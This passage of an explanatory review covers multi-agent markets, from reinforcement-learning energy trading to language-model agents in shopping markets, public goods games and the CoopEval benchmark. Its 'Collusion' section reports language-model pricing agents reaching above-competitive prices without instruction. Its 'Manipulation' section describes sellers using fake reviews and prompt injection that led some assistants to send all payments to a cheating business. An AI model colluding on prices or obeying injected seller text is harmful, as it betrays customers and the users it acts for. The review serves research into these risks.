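| Average local price | 111 | 119 | 254 |
| Average surplus (+) or shortfall (−), kWh | −4.5 | +46.5 | −58.0 |
| Standard deviation of that balance, kWh | 57.4 | 93.5 | 39.1 |

Independent learners earned nearly as much reward as the central controller, but they traded less with each other, paid more than twice as much and always drew power from outside. Their shortfall varied little, which Salazar-Peña and colleagues count as an advantage because a grid company can plan for it. The algorithm also mattered a great deal. An asynchronous version of PPO produced the result in the table, while soft actor-critic, a method that rewards agents for acting randomly, averaged only 55 with independent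 learning.

The paper's headline result is that independent learners reached 91.7% of the central controller's coordination. That percentage is close to their average reward divided by the controller's best reward of 3,272. On the paper's own coordination score, which measures how closely supply matches demand, independent learners scored 0.7 and the controller scored 0.9, a ratio of about 78%.

The indicators may not be responsible for the results either. All nine set-ups included them, so the experiments don't show how well independent learners would have done with only prices and information about their own buildings. The environment also used a single random seed. A further test with up to 34 agents measured only training time. For the best independent learners, this rose from 52 minutes with two agents to 149 minutes with 34.

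One of the indicators may have encouraged high prices. Salazar-Peña and colleagues define social welfare as price times quantity, added up over all trades, which is turnover. If the price doubles and the same energy changes hands, this measure doubles although the traders are no better off overall. Independent learners scored highest on it, at 44,545 compared with 33,023 for the central controller. Because the cooperation factor includes this indicator, higher prices can raise everyone's bonus. But the central controller had the same incentive and kept prices low, so the indicator can't fully explain the high prices. They suggest that agents bid aggressively because they couldn't be sure of finding supply.

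These experiments simulate everything, including the weather, demand, network and payments. Solar output follows a bell-shaped curve centred on noon, with random noise for clouds.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) models a different arrangement, drawing on work with Israel's system operator. The operator plans production a day ahead and sets the prices at which it buys and sells electricity. Homes and private companies with batteries then trade with the grid to maximise their own profit. They don't have to follow the operator's plan, so it influences them mainly through prices.

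In this model, the operator is a planner that has to learn how agents respond. If it fixes a shortage at 6 p.m. by offering a high price for electricity at that hour, owners may save their batteries for 6 p.m. the next day and leave a shortage at 5.

### Can language models trade?

A language-model agent receives the rules and recent events as text and replies with a choice or a message. It has never played the game before, but its training included a large amount of human writing about bargaining, fairness and game theory.

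At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's gain was that value minus the price.

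The researchers tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models, with five runs per experiment. When the market showed each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible total for customers. Results were lower with an ordinary text search, but the larger commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu.

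When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o as the assistant, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted them all, but this didn't improve its results.

Assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. They hardly ever chose the third. Sellers therefore gain more from replying quickly than from charging less. But in the barter simulation with apple and banana farmers, the environment completed the most generous offer first. A market for language models could copy that rule by collecting offers for a fixed time and sorting them by price before the assistant sees any.

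These experiments are about shopping, where a purchase harms nobody outside the deal. They show that language models can search, negotiate and pay, but they don't show that such trades would resolve a social dilemma.

### Do they choose to sanction each other?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a public goods game based on an experiment with people. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent:

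1. joined a group with sanctions or a group without them
2. contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's fund, which grew by 60% and was shared equally
3. could spend further tokens on sanctions if it had joined the group that allowed them.

A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1, so it was a transfer, while a token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

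If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only about 4.6, a loss of 15.4. The others could make up for that loss with 16 reward tokens, or deter free-riding with 6 punishment tokens, one from each. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
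|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama agents contributed most but earned less than GPT-4o agents. Without punishment, their contributions would have earned them about 51 tokens each per round, but they earned about 4 fewer. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so each agent probably spent about one per round on average. Much of this punishment was probably wasted, because the agents were already contributing nearly everything.

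Models trained to reason step by step, such as o1-mini, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can lead models towards individually rational but collectively harmful choices. Some of these results rest on little data, since o1-preview played only one run. The prompts also didn't give agents a goal, so the experiment partly measured what each model does without one.

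*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later told every agent to maximise its own points, and the difference between the two kinds of model largely disappeared. Newer models defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first, though GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, still cooperated about half the time in most games. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instruction. But owners will normally give their agents a goal, so good behaviour without one offers little reassurance.

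### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation compared

Tewolde and colleagues used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played every possible combination of opponents in four dilemmas with two or three players. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, and another was a three-player public goods game. The researchers compared a single round without any mechanism with the following rules:

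- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their choice to a program whose plan is public. It might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
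- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
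| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with full records can all support full cooperation in these games. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each of them, so agents have to find the cooperative one. A good contract makes this easier because it can make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. With reputation, an agent has to judge a stranger from a short record. Agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations under reputation, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

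The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common, as they would if users switched to better agents. This pushes out the remaining cooperators when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it pushes out models that play badly, and cooperation becomes nearly universal. Each combination of models played only three times, so it is less certain which model would win than that cooperation would rise.

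Contracts were also harder for weaker models to use. In the Stag Hunt, where players only need to coordinate, contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which has no benefit when the contract already determines which move earns the most.

### Designed economies for agents

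Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that people should design markets for AI agents deliberately instead of letting them grow by accident. They call these markets sandbox economies and classify them by whether they arise on their own or by design, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is open or closed. They expect the present course to lead to an unplanned economy with an open boundary, where a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs.

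Their proposals include auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, so that richer users can't outbid everyone else. They also suggest "mission economies", which are markets set up to direct agents towards a shared goal, and systems for checking agents' identities and records and for holding someone accountable for what the agents do.

This is a proposal without experiments, and its parts conflict. A closed boundary limits the damage from a crash, but the currency must still buy something people want, or their agents have no reason to earn it. The more useful the currency becomes, the more people will want to exchange it for money, and those exchanges reopen the boundary.

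### Unequal bargaining power

Equal budgets also don't make agents equally skilled. Under contracts in *CoopEval*, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale above, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Claude's results varied widely between games, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". If people's agents differ this much, those with weaker agents could lose money on contracts that raise the group's total earnings.

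Selection can reduce this problem, because users have a reason to stop using an agent that others exploit. But they can switch only if they notice the losses and can afford a better agent. Bargaining skill may also matter less when a market offers everyone the same posted price.

### Collusion

Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

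The Traveler's Dilemma, one of the games in *CoopEval*, has a similar structure. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If both name 5, each gets 5, but if one names 4 instead, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. Without a mechanism, the newer models undercut each other, which is what customers would want from competing sellers. Repetition, mediators and contracts helped models avoid such outcomes across the four games. Because the games include no customers, the benchmark counts this as success.

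A ban on contracts between sellers would remove only one route to collusion, because sellers in a real market meet repeatedly, and repetition alone brought the models to almost full cooperation after selection. Regulators would therefore have to look at prices as well as messages.

### Manipulation

In some of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a business used its description to claim invented awards and reviews, falsely warn of food poisoning at its competitors, or insert text that looked like an instruction to the assistant (prompt injection). Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these attacks, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the cheating business after a prompt injection.

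More capable models were mostly better at resisting sellers' lies, but a model that resisted lies could still choose carelessly. In some tests, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, which a fast seller could exploit without making any false claims.

### Which assumptions hold?

Energy markets come close to meeting the assumption of **transferable reward**, because the payments are in money and so is the bill that an owner wants to lower. In the language-model experiments, points matter to the agents because of an instruction in the prompt. If that instruction is vague, or an older habit is stronger, a transfer of points may not change what an agent does. Tewolde and colleagues add that some things can't be transferred at full value, such as an object its owner is emotionally attached to.

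A trusted enforcer needs to be able to check whether people met the terms. A meter can record how much electricity a household uses, and the grid company can bill for it. But when the market pays people to use less, nobody can measure what they would have used otherwise. A household that normally uses 5 units could use 8 for a few days, then collect a payment for returning to 5. In Microsoft's market, a central system handles payments, but it doesn't stop a restaurant from inventing an award. *CoopEval* avoids this problem because its contracts depend only on moves the program can see. A contract between real businesses might promise "good service", and someone would have to judge whether the customer got it.

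Agents in the energy simulations learn from their rewards, but the simulations run for 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. Although rewards levelled off within 300 days, that would still mean most of a year of bad trades for a real hospital. Agents would have to train in a simulator first, and their strategies would be only as good as the simulator's model of the neighbours.

Language-model agents in these experiments don't update their networks after a payment. They can respond to a payment only if it appears in the text they see, as it does when a game repeats. In Microsoft's market, nothing carried over from one purchase to the next, so an assistant cheated by a restaurant could go straight back to it. Because the networks don't change, some of the problems that learning caused in earlier markets also disappear. A seller that starts from its instructions each time won't keep working for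 free because of payments it received long ago. A buyer won't slowly learn that it can stop paying, though a capable model may work that out before its first trade.
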